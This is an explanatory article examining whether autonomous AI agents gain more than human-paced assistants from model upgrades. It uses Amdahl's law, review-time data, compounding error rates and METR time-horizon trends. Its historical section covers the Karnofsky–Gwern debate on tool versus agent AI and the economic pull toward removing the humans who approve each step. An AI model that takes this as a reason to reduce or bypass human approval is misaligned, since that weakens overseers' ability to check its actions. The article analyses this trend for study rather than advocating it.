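# Do autonomous AI systems gain more than human-paced assistants each time the underlying models improve?

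## What exactly is being claimed?

A person can put questions to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and weigh each answer. A company can also build the same model into software that works through a long task alone. Both uses can switch to a better model when one comes out, but some writers on AI argue that the autonomous software gains more from the switch. They reason that an assistant's gains are limited by how fast a person can read and decide, while autonomous software has no such limit. If they are right, each improvement in the shared models shifts the balance towards autonomous AI, whatever the people who made the improvement intended.

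The claim is that a better underlying model helps an autonomous system more than it helps an assistant working at a person's pace. For example, a law firm might need to add a new data-protection clause to 200 supplier contracts. A lawyer asks the model for a draft for each contract, then reads and corrects it before opening the next, and finishes 20 in a day. Overnight, a program running the same model handles the other 180. It finds the right place in each contract, drafts the clause, compares it with the firm's template and saves the file. When the firm switches to a better model, the lawyer's drafts need fewer corrections, but she still reads every one. The overnight program makes mistakes in fewer contracts, and the firm may start giving it thousands of contracts, or harder ones.

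### The two modes, and what counts as value

The lawyer's day is an example of *human-paced assistance*, in which a person reads each result and decides what to do before the work continues. The overnight program is an *autonomous system*, or *agent*, which carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Much real use falls between these two extremes.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. An operator plans and calls on the AI for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with it. A consultant offers preferences and feedback while the AI leads, an approver steps in only when the AI needs a decision or gets stuck, and an observer just monitors. In their running example, a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States,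 and the request, model and tools are the same at every level. As an operator, the user decides to start with published reports, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises pages on demand. As a consultant, the user comments on a research plan the agent drew up, and the agent does the reading.

Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation. Their designers disagree about what moves a system up the scale. In the scheme of Morris and colleagues, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes it, autonomy rises as capability improves, whereas Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate design decision for developers. Both can be right, since capability determines which levels are worth using and the developer still chooses among them. But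 the claim about unequal gains needs the separation that Feng and colleagues draw, because comparing two uses of one model only makes sense if the use can vary while the model stays the same. The claim also extends naturally to supervised agents. An agent that stops for approval every hour waits on a person less than the lawyer's assistant does but more than the overnight program does, so it should gain an intermediate amount.

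A *general capability gain* is an improvement in a model that raises its performance across many kinds of task, whatever product uses it. A better screen layout for lawyers does not qualify, because it helps only one of the uses. *Value* means the worth of finished, usable work, minus the harm from errors and the cost of human time and computing. For example, if ten of the 180 overnight clauses expose the firm to lawsuits and nobody notices, the batch may be worth less than the lawyer's 20.

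### The argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Assisted work takes human time, because someone must read, judge and decide.
2. That time does not shrink in step with the model's capability.
3. Autonomous work does not wait for that human time.
4. So when both uses move to the same better model, autonomous use gains more value.

Premise 2 requires only that the lawyer's time fall more slowly than the model improves, so she can read faster as the drafts get cleaner. Given that premise, a simple formula gives the most that assistance can gain.

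Premise 3 is easier to doubt. Someone may have to check the overnight batch before the firm can send it out, in which case the human time has only moved to the morning.

The three premises do not quite establish the conclusion. An agent that isn't limited by human time can still be limited by the price of computing, its own error rate, or a supplier who takes two weeks to sign. The argument also has to assume, though its defenders often leave this unstated, that such limits constrain autonomous work less than human time constrains assisted work.

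### Three readings of "gains less"

People who say that assistance gains less from better models may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

On the *ceiling reading*, a better model no longer adds anything to what a person with an assistant can do. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a ceiling exists. A lawyer, for example, may have an upper limit on her output and still be far below it.

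On the *percentage reading*, assistance can keep improving, but at a lower rate than autonomous use. On the *absolute reading*, assistance gains fewer dollars' worth of finished work than autonomous use. This gap is the *difference in gains*, the rise in value from autonomous use minus the rise from human-paced use.

Percentage and absolute gains can give different answers when one mode starts from a much larger base. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm gets $1,000 of value a day from assisted work and $100 from autonomous work, and that each new model adds 20% to the first and doubles the second. The first new model adds $200 a day to assisted work and $100 to autonomous work, so autonomous work gains more in percentage terms but less in dollars.

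| | Assisted value | Autonomous value | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | $1,000 | $100 | |
| After one upgrade | $1,200 (+$200) | $200 (+$100) | −$100 |
| After two upgrades | $1,440 (+$240) | $400 (+$200) | −$40 |
| After three upgrades | $1,728 (+$288) | $800 (+$400) | +$112 |

The claim is true in percentage terms in every row. In dollar terms, it is false for the first two upgrades and becomes true with the third. At these rates, the total value of autonomous work first exceeds that of assisted work at the fifth upgrade, when it reaches $3,200 against about $2,490.

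So a higher percentage gain eventually becomes a higher absolute gain, provided the rates hold. If autonomous value stopped doubling after the second upgrade and grew by 30% per upgrade from then on, the third upgrade would add only $120 to it, compared with $288 for assistance, even though autonomy would still have the higher percentage gain.

The table also distinguishes which mode gains more from which mode is ahead. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on office tasks that involve many linked files, 20 domain experts who could use agents as optional tools clearly outscored fully autonomous agents at every level of difficulty. This result shows who was ahead with the models of the day, but either mode could gain more from the next ones.

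### The comparison that would test it

A direct test needs four measurements. Take an old model and a new one, use each in both modes on the same tasks, and record the value produced. Write *H* for the value of human-paced use and *A* for the value of autonomous use. The difference in gains is then

(*A* with new model − *A* with old model) − (*H* with new model − *H* with old model).

A positive result supports the absolute reading. Testing the percentage reading requires the ratios of new to old instead, and the ceiling reading predicts that the second bracket is zero. The surrounding software has to stay fixed, or the result will combine the effects of a better model and a better product. The choice of tasks can also affect the result, because a set of short tasks that a person can easily supervise leaves out the large overnight batches where autonomy should do best.

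Few researchers have filled in all four cells. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of agents operating professional software, comes close on a small scale. Its authors ran two models, the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL and OpenAI's stronger GPT-5, on tasks in the code editor VSCode. In one condition the agent worked alone. In another a human expert watched and took over when it went badly wrong. On the harder tasks the success rates were:

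| | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 6.7% | 26.7% | 20 points |
| With human takeover | 66.7% | 73.3% | about 7 points |

The stronger model raised the lone agent's success rate by about 13 points more than it raised the rate of the agent working with an expert, but the lone agent was still far behind. This is weak evidence. The percentages are consistent with a set of just 15 tasks, which would mean the lone agent gained three successes and the agent with an expert gained one. The models also came from two different companies, rather than being an old and a new version of the same model. And an expert who corrects a running agent is in the middle of the autonomy scale, some way from the lawyer who reads every clause.

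Success rate also misses part of the value of a better model. On the easier tasks, the agents with human takeover succeeded every time with either model, so by that measure they gained nothing from the stronger one. But the expert's time at the controls fell from 20.8 seconds a task with the weaker model to 16.0 with the stronger, and on the harder tasks from 62.4 to 47.5. A measure of value should count those savings and also the time the expert spent watching, which these figures leave out.

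*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which shows how much the answer can depend on the measure. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, and everyone outside a control group used one of 13 language models. On analytical tasks, expert graders marked both the participants' work and answers the models had produced alone. Each tenfold increase in the computation used for training raised the models' own grades by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the best averaged above 6. People using the models scored around 4.35 whichever one they had, so better models did not improve the quality of assisted work. Yet across all the tasks, each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8%, which is also a gain. Calculating the difference in gains would require putting grades and hours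 on a common scale and accounting for the cost of the models' unaided work in the same way.

### Where the argument came from

The argument grew out of a dispute about safety. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He complained, among other things, that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. His example of the alternative, a "tool", was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. In his terms, both tools and agents work out which action would best serve some aim, but a tool reports that action in a form people can use, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that even a very advanced AI could run in tool mode, where it would be "extraordinarily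 useful but far more safe".

Karnofsky distinguishes systems that advise from systems that act, which is not quite the same as distinguishing human-paced systems from machine-paced ones. A tool in his sense could produce a 400-page plan that a hurried user approves with one click.

Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be abandoning ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. But people can want agents without being reckless. In the comments under his post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a system administrator described the usual practice in that job, which is to write a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

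The essayist Gwern turned that pull into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which gives two reasons to expect agents to win out. The economic reason is that agents are better at acting and can replace the humans who would otherwise approve and execute each step. Gwern notes that if a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the rest cannot make the system more than twice as fast. As the AI gets better, the gain from replacing the human grows. The claim about unequal gains comes directly from this argument about human pace.

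Gwern mixes the argument about speed with one about human error, which is a reason to remove the human even when speed doesn't matter. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, human judgment at first added a good deal to the programs' strength. From around 2007, on Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

Gwern's other reason is that a system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and what to try next will learn more than one that takes what it is given. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict human moves, and then reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. If Gwern is right, this explains why training through action yields better models, but not which use of the finished model gains more, because the lawyer can consult a model trained that way as easily as the overnight program can run on it.

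In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. His fuller account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives a reason closer to Gwern's point about learning than to the one about pace. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards, might make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools, but also a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

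### Why the difference in gains matters

Part of the appeal of tool AI was that it could come before agents. Karnofsky hoped that a powerful tool would help people work out how to make agents safe before anyone relied on them, and some people today still want assistance to stay ahead of autonomy. For them, it matters in practice whether agents gain more than assistants from better models. If agents do, a laboratory that trains a better model to improve its assistant also improves its agents, and by more. On the ceiling reading, the assistant would not improve. If only the percentage reading holds, assistance still gets the larger share of each improvement for a time, as in the first two upgrades in the invented table, and a great deal depends on how long that period lasts. If the claim is false, perhaps because agents' work needs so much checking that human time limits it too, better shared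 models need not put assistance at a disadvantage.

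## How does human time limit what a better assistant can add?

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The rest still runs step by step, which limits the speed of the whole program. Mathews (2026), in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, applies this rule to people who work with AI. Nobody can speed up the time a person spends on judgment, so that time limits how fast the assisted work can go.

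### Amdahl's law for assisted work

Let a task take one unit of time without AI. With AI, a person must still spend a fraction *h* of that time on it, which is the *human time share*. The AI does the rest *k* times as fast as the person would have. The task now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*, so

speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

As *k* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches 1/*h* but never exceeds it.

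Suppose a lawyer has a ten-hour task and must do two hours of it herself, so that *h* is 0.2.

| AI speed on the rest (*k*) | Time for the task | Speedup | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 hours | 1.67 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 hours | 2.5 | 50% |
| 8 | 3 hours | 3.33 | 33% |
| 16 | 2.5 hours | 4 | 20% |
| unlimited | 2 hours | 5 | |

A process with a human share gains a smaller percentage from each doubling than the 100% it would gain with no human share. For speed, this follows from the formula as long as *h* stays the same. The absolute gains take longer to shrink. In 100 hours the lawyer finishes 10 tasks without the speedup, then 16.7, 25, 33.3 and 40 after successive doublings, so the third doubling adds as many tasks as the second.

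The formula assumes the lawyer sits idle while the model works. She could instead start several tasks at once and read one draft while the model writes the others. If a finished draft is always waiting for her, she already works at the full rate of 1/*h*, five times her old rate, and a faster model would not speed her up. In practice, people often wait. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) recorded people building apps by chatting with an AI tool, and found that generation took up a quarter of the recorded time and that the builders mostly watched while it ran. Instant generation would make them at most a third faster.

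Filling every gap in a reviewer's time makes finished drafts pile up, because the reviewer is never free. According to a standard result from queueing theory that Mathews cites, the backlog is about nine times as long when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time as when she is busy half the time.

### What people spend the time on

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) divides the human effort in AI-assisted work into four parts: stating what is wanted, breaking the job into pieces the AI can handle, checking the output, and correcting it. For a lawyer, checking includes reading the draft, judging whether it protects the client, and deciding whether to accept it.

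In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 67 programmers described how they had lost time when using coding agents. About half (49%) named wrong or poor output, 21% named prompting and steering, 18% named verifying, and 24% named problems unrelated to the model, such as outages. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) asked developers about six tasks. By the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code, but reviewing was the only task for which the average answer showed no time saved.

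Some of these activities have well-measured speeds. An advanced typist can type about 120 words a minute, so a 600-word request takes about five minutes. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. Training cannot raise this rate very far because the eye makes only four or five stops a second and sees only seven or eight letters clearly at each. Above 1,000 words a minute, people lose much of the meaning.

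People read even more slowly when they are looking for mistakes. Brysbaert describes two older tests in which students had to find an awkward word in each short, college-level paragraph. They averaged 212 words a minute on one test and between 130 and 154 on the other. The lawyer's reading of a draft clause is probably closer to those tests than to ordinary reading.

The speed of deciding is harder to measure. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements from most of a century and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Their figures include about 5 bits a second for choosing among options in a laboratory, 10 for typing, 13 for listening to English and 28 to 45 for reading it. Only differences that change the outcome count as information, such as which key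 a typist presses but not how hard (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026).

In laboratory experiments, the time people take to choose grows with the logarithm of the number of options, a finding that *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* traces to Hick's experiments in 1952. At 5 bits a second, picking one option out of 32 takes one second. Professional decisions can take much longer than this rate implies. A lawyer deciding whether to approve a clause has only two options, which would take a fifth of a second at the laboratory rate, but she needs minutes because the answer depends on what she has read and what she can imagine going wrong. The research does support the narrower claim that human information rates differ little from task to task and that a faster interface may not raise them, so we should not expect people to speed up as the models improve.

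A person reading 238 words a minute for eight hours without a break would read about 114,000 words. Assuming one copy of a model produces 50 words a second, it would write 4.3 million words in 24 hours, which would take that person about 38 eight-hour days to read. A firm can also run many copies.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks based on real professional work in 44 occupations. On 220 of the tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to assess a finished version. GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced its version in about four and a half minutes, so it could have made 24 more while an expert assessed one.

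### Estimates of the human time share

The same figures give an estimate of *h*. Assessment took 109 of 404 minutes, or 27% of the original time, so a person who assesses every draft can't work more than 3.7 times as fast as before. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) also includes GPT-5's drafting time, which lowers the limit to 3.56 times. Lijo describes this limit as an instance of Amdahl's law.

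OpenAI's models were still far below that ceiling. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the result if the expert tried the model once, assessed the draft and redid the whole task unless the draft was better than a human expert's version.

| Model | Drafts better than the expert's | Drafting speed relative to an expert | Speedup after assessment and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
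| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

The better models drafted more slowly, yet they saved the expert more time, so *k* should not be read as the model's capability. All four models drafted so fast that *k* hardly mattered, and almost all the benefit of a better model came from the expert having less work to redo. On the same arithmetic, a model whose drafts won 80% of the time would give a speedup of about 2.1, and one whose drafts always won would reach the ceiling of 3.56. Raising the win rate from 39% to 80% adds 0.96 to the speedup, and raising it from 80% to 100% adds almost 1.5. With assessment time fixed, the returns to a better model can therefore keep rising until the speedup reaches its ceiling.

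The calculation probably makes GPT-5 look less useful than it was. It assumes the expert redoes every losing draft from scratch, although the most common verdict on a sample of those drafts was "usable, but not as good as the human version". But it also omits the time an expert would spend writing the request.

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had its own model, Claude, estimate how much time it saved people in 100,000 conversations. The tasks would otherwise have taken roughly 90 minutes on average, and the estimated saving was 80%. The remaining 20% is only a rough guide to *h*, because it includes time spent waiting for Claude, which makes the human part smaller, and leaves out any checking after the conversation ended, which could make it a good deal larger. Savings ranged from about 95% for compiling information from reports to 20%, a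 speedup of 1.25, for checking diagnostic images.

In a later sample, Anthropic (2026) estimated speedups of 9 times for requests that take a high-school education to understand and 12 times for those that take a college degree, which would leave 11% and 8% of the original time. But Claude succeeded at only 66% of the college-level tasks. If a person had to redo the failures from scratch, the speedup for those tasks would fall from 12 times to about 2.4 times.

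All these estimates record how people spend their time now, but the ceiling depends on the least human time that the work requires. The GDPval experts wrote detailed justifications for their verdicts, which an employer might not need. The lawyer may read every contract in full only because her firm has always done so. In such cases the true *h* is lower than the recorded one, so the ceiling is higher.

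The calculated ceiling can also be too high. Suppose that five of the lawyer's ten hours went on useless paperwork, which the firm could abolish without AI. Her two hours would then be 40% of a five-hour task, and the maximum gain from AI would fall from 5 times to 2.5 times. To find the real minimum of human time, a researcher would have to hold the quality of the result fixed and find the least human time anyone needs to achieve it. None of the estimates above does this, so the ceilings calculated from them are rough illustrations.

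### Can a better model shrink the human share?

The formula treats *h* as fixed, but a better model can reduce it. Cleaner drafts need fewer corrections, and if the model reliably marks the two clauses it has changed, the lawyer doesn't have to review the other thirty pages. Cutting *h* from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the ceiling on the speedup, from 5 to 10. With *k* at 16, the speedup rises from 4 to 6.4.

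How much this helps assistance depends on how fast *h* falls. If *h* started at 0.2 with *k* at 2 and halved every time *k* doubled, the speedup would be 1.67, then 3.08, 5.93 and 11.6. It would nearly double with each improvement, almost keeping up with a process that used no human time. The argument for unequal gains holds only if *h* falls more slowly than that.

Lijo's analysis suggests that as drafts become more accurate, checking time falls slowly at first and then drops to zero. It calculates how long a sensible person would check a draft, given the chance of an error and the consequences of missing it. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to undo if it gets through. To minimise the total time lost, a person should check for about 18 minutes if 30% of drafts contain an error and about 6 minutes if 3% do, so a tenfold drop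 in the error rate cuts checking time by two thirds. Once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, checking takes more time than it saves, and the person should not check at all.

But a lawyer who has stopped reading the drafts is no longer using human-paced assistance as defined here, because *h* has fallen so far that the assistant has become an autonomous system. She also needs to know that the error rate is low enough. By Lijo's calculation, she would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident of that.

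Checking time may drop more suddenly than the formula for checking implies. Lijo had an AI model review short financial briefs and told it how often the drafts were wrong. In 96% of the reviews, it looked up either every figure or none, and it switched from none to all as the stated error rate rose from 2% to 5%. The experiment involved no people, but if people behaved this way, their checking time would stay flat through several improvements in the model and then fall to zero.

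Besides checking and correcting, *h* includes the time a person takes to state what they want. Liang simulated a person directing an AI through thousands of decisions. In 30% of them, the AI could not predict what the person wanted. With the weaker AI, the person spent 0.84 units of effort per decision. The simulation's settings imply that 0.49 of this went on correcting errors, 0.30 on stating what was wanted and 0.05 on checking. With a stronger AI, the total fell to 0.36 because correcting almost disappeared. Stating what was wanted still took 0.30, more than four fifths of the new total.

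That result depends on the assumption that a stronger AI is no better at guessing what people want. When Liang varied this ability, effort per decision fell from 1.05 units when the AI inferred none of a person's wishes to 0.06 when it inferred 99% of them. Mathews is more pessimistic, arguing that better models need less clarification and verification from people, but almost as much input on matters of taste and new decisions. Neither writer has measurements that would settle the question. Models will probably get better at inferring routine preferences, such as a firm's house style. It is less clear how any model could infer what a client wants from a merger before the client has decided.

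People can also reduce *h* without a better model. Mathews describes an AI agent that made a change across 67 files in 20 to 30 minutes. He reviewed the result in a few minutes because automated tests had already checked it against the specification. He estimates that verification would have taken hours without the tests.

There is little direct evidence on whether *h* is falling in ordinary use. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected real sessions with coding agents from January to September 2026, when several better models came out. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent or objected to its work stayed roughly stable. This measure counts interventions, not minutes, and the users may have moved on to harder work. Mathews expects such a pattern, with the human share falling as a team removes sources of friction and rising again when it attempts something more ambitious.

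A falling *h* therefore helps assistance most where people now spend their time repairing bad drafts, or where tests can replace reading. Much of today's human time seems to be of this kind, since the programmers complained about wrong output more than twice as often as about prompting and steering. Where people spend most of their time working out what to ask for, a better model raises the ceiling much less.

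### More value from each decision

Amdahl's law limits how many decisions a person can make in a day, but a better model can still make each decision worth more. A doctor can read a correct diagnosis as quickly as a wrong one. If she sees 20 patients a day and a better model's advice is worth 30% more per patient, the total value of the day's advice rises by 30% even though she works no faster.

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with AI took 119 seconds longer per case but scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning, according to Lijo. Speed can therefore be the wrong measure of what an assistant adds. The trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show how much a better model would add.

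The model can also do more work behind each answer. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) compares Amdahl's formula with a later one, Gustafson's law, in which the job grows with the machine. Suppose the lawyer works for two hours of a ten-hour day, and the AI works for the other eight at *k* times human speed. The day then contains 2 + 8*k* hours' worth of work: 34 hours when *k* is 4, 66 when it is 8 and 130 when it is 16. She might still read a single page of advice, now based on hundreds of precedents instead of a dozen. This works only if she doesn't need more time to check the page when more work has gone into it. The value of the advice also doesn't grow in proportion to the hours of work, because the two-hundredth precedent rarely changes it.

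The person also has to use the better answer. In Merali's experiment, better models did not raise the grades of assisted work. Lijo's analysis of checking may explain why. In the example above, a person who checks for the most efficient length of time lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the model's error rate is 30% or 3%. The better model saves her time but does not make the finished work more accurate. This applies only to errors she can find, and does not cover a diagnosis she would never have thought of herself.

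Some work has little room to become more valuable. Once a data-protection clause says what the firm's template requires, a more capable model can't make it much better, and further value must come from handling more contracts. Diagnoses, investments and decisions about which drug to test have much more room for improvement.

Better decisions are a good argument against the view that a better model adds nothing to assisted work, but a weaker one against the claim that autonomous use gains more, because an autonomous system running the same model also makes better decisions. In both modes, the value produced is roughly the number of decisions multiplied by the average value of each. If that average rises by the same proportion in both, any difference in percentage gains must come from how much the number of decisions grows.

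The law firm's overnight program can go from 180 contracts to thousands, while the lawyer has time to read only a limited number. But a hospital with 40 new patients a day has only 40 diagnoses to make, however fast the system is. If the doctors accept the better diagnoses, an upgrade adds the same value whether or not they read each one. Full autonomy would save the doctors' time, but it would have done so with the old model too, so that saving is not a gain from the upgrade.

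## Why might autonomous systems gain more, and how fast have they gained?

A lawyer who reads every clause a model writes can correct its mistakes one at a time, but when a program runs overnight with nobody to correct it, one early mistake can spoil hours of later work. An unreliable model is therefore much less useful for unattended work than for assistance. But unattended work has more to gain as the model improves, and a firm can multiply that gain by running many copies of the program at once.

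### Small errors over a long job

Suppose a client wants to buy a company, and an agent reviews the company's records. It finds a lease, notes when the lease ends, looks up who can renew it, and so on, with each step relying on the ones before. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the review, the agent completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. The length it completes half the time is

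*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 99% accuracy this is about 69 steps. At 99.5% it is about 138, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

| Errors per step | Length completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 steps | 13% |
| 1% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 61% |
| 0.25% | 277 steps | 78% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and argues that tests made up of short questions can hide progress. From the top of the table to the bottom, the length of job a model can finish rises eightfold, but its accuracy per step rises by less than two percentage points, which could look like almost no improvement. A lawyer who checks each step also benefits, because she corrects one step in 400 instead of one in 50, but she still has to read every step.

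The gains in the last column are less dramatic. Successive halvings of the error rate add roughly 24, 24 and 17 percentage points to the chance of finishing a 100-step job, and later ones must add less because success cannot exceed 100%. So the firm gets the full benefit of a more accurate model only if it has longer jobs to hand over. Its 180 supplier contracts are separate jobs rather than one long one, because a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. If each contract takes 20 steps, going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy raises the number handled without a mistake from about 147 to 163.

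People who check on an agent occasionally also benefit from compounding. Liang calculates how many steps an agent can take before its chance of still being on track falls below a chosen level. If that level is 80%, a person has to check every 22 steps at 99% accuracy per step and every 44 steps at 99.5%. That halves the number of checks, a benefit the lawyer who reads every step does not get.

The formula assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that it never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half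 its runs within 15 turns.

Accuracy per step fell as the runs went on, partly because earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When researchers put wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem.

Reasoning also sharply increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were equally likely at every step, these figures would imply one error in about 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 540 for Gemini. Someone checking a few single additions would probably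 find no mistakes by either. Many more things can go wrong in real jobs than in adding numbers, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, so the gaps may not be the same size in legal work.

Compounding helps explain why success at long jobs can appear abruptly from one model to the next. In Liang's example, raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 0.6% to 37%.

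An agent that fixes half of its mistakes can go as far as one that makes half as many. If it errs in 1% of steps, fixing half of those errors lets it last about 138 steps instead of 69. If a better model errs in only 0.5% of steps and fixes three quarters of those errors, it lasts about 554 steps, a fourfold gain from one upgrade. But some mistakes are hard for the agent to notice. If it misunderstands the client's concern at the start, the review can be useless even if every later step is correct.

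### How fast the length of tasks has grown

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, instead of by steps. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

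A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

| Model | When METR published the estimate | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
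| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. Growth has sped up, and the latest doubling time is about 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

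Even people close to the work did not expect this pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a working week of about 40 hours near the top of the range she thought likely. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, more than double the estimate for a model released two and a half months before it.

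The longest horizons are also the least certain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

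The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

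However, each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

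These measurements cover only autonomous work, and they track its length rather than its value. The tasks come with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test. The trend is good evidence that agents gain quickly on well-defined technical work, but we can't use it to estimate how much more a law firm would earn.

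### What happens at higher success rates?

A firm would rarely hand over a job that the agent gets wrong half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how much shorter the job must be for the agent to succeed more often. He noticed that METR's early data roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. If the risk is constant, an agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success.

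On this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours, a 90% horizon of about 6 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. With the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be about 22 months. The 50% horizon can therefore grow well ahead of the work that firms are willing to leave unattended.

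The 35 minutes is a very rough guess. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a more flexible curve suggested that every model's risk of failure fell as the task went on. That would make agents better at very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse at short ones, so their 99% horizons would probably be even shorter. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

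The risk of failure may not fall within a task. Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so the tasks still running later are mostly easy, and the risk seems to fall even if it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that curves like METR's cannot rule out a risk that rises within each task.

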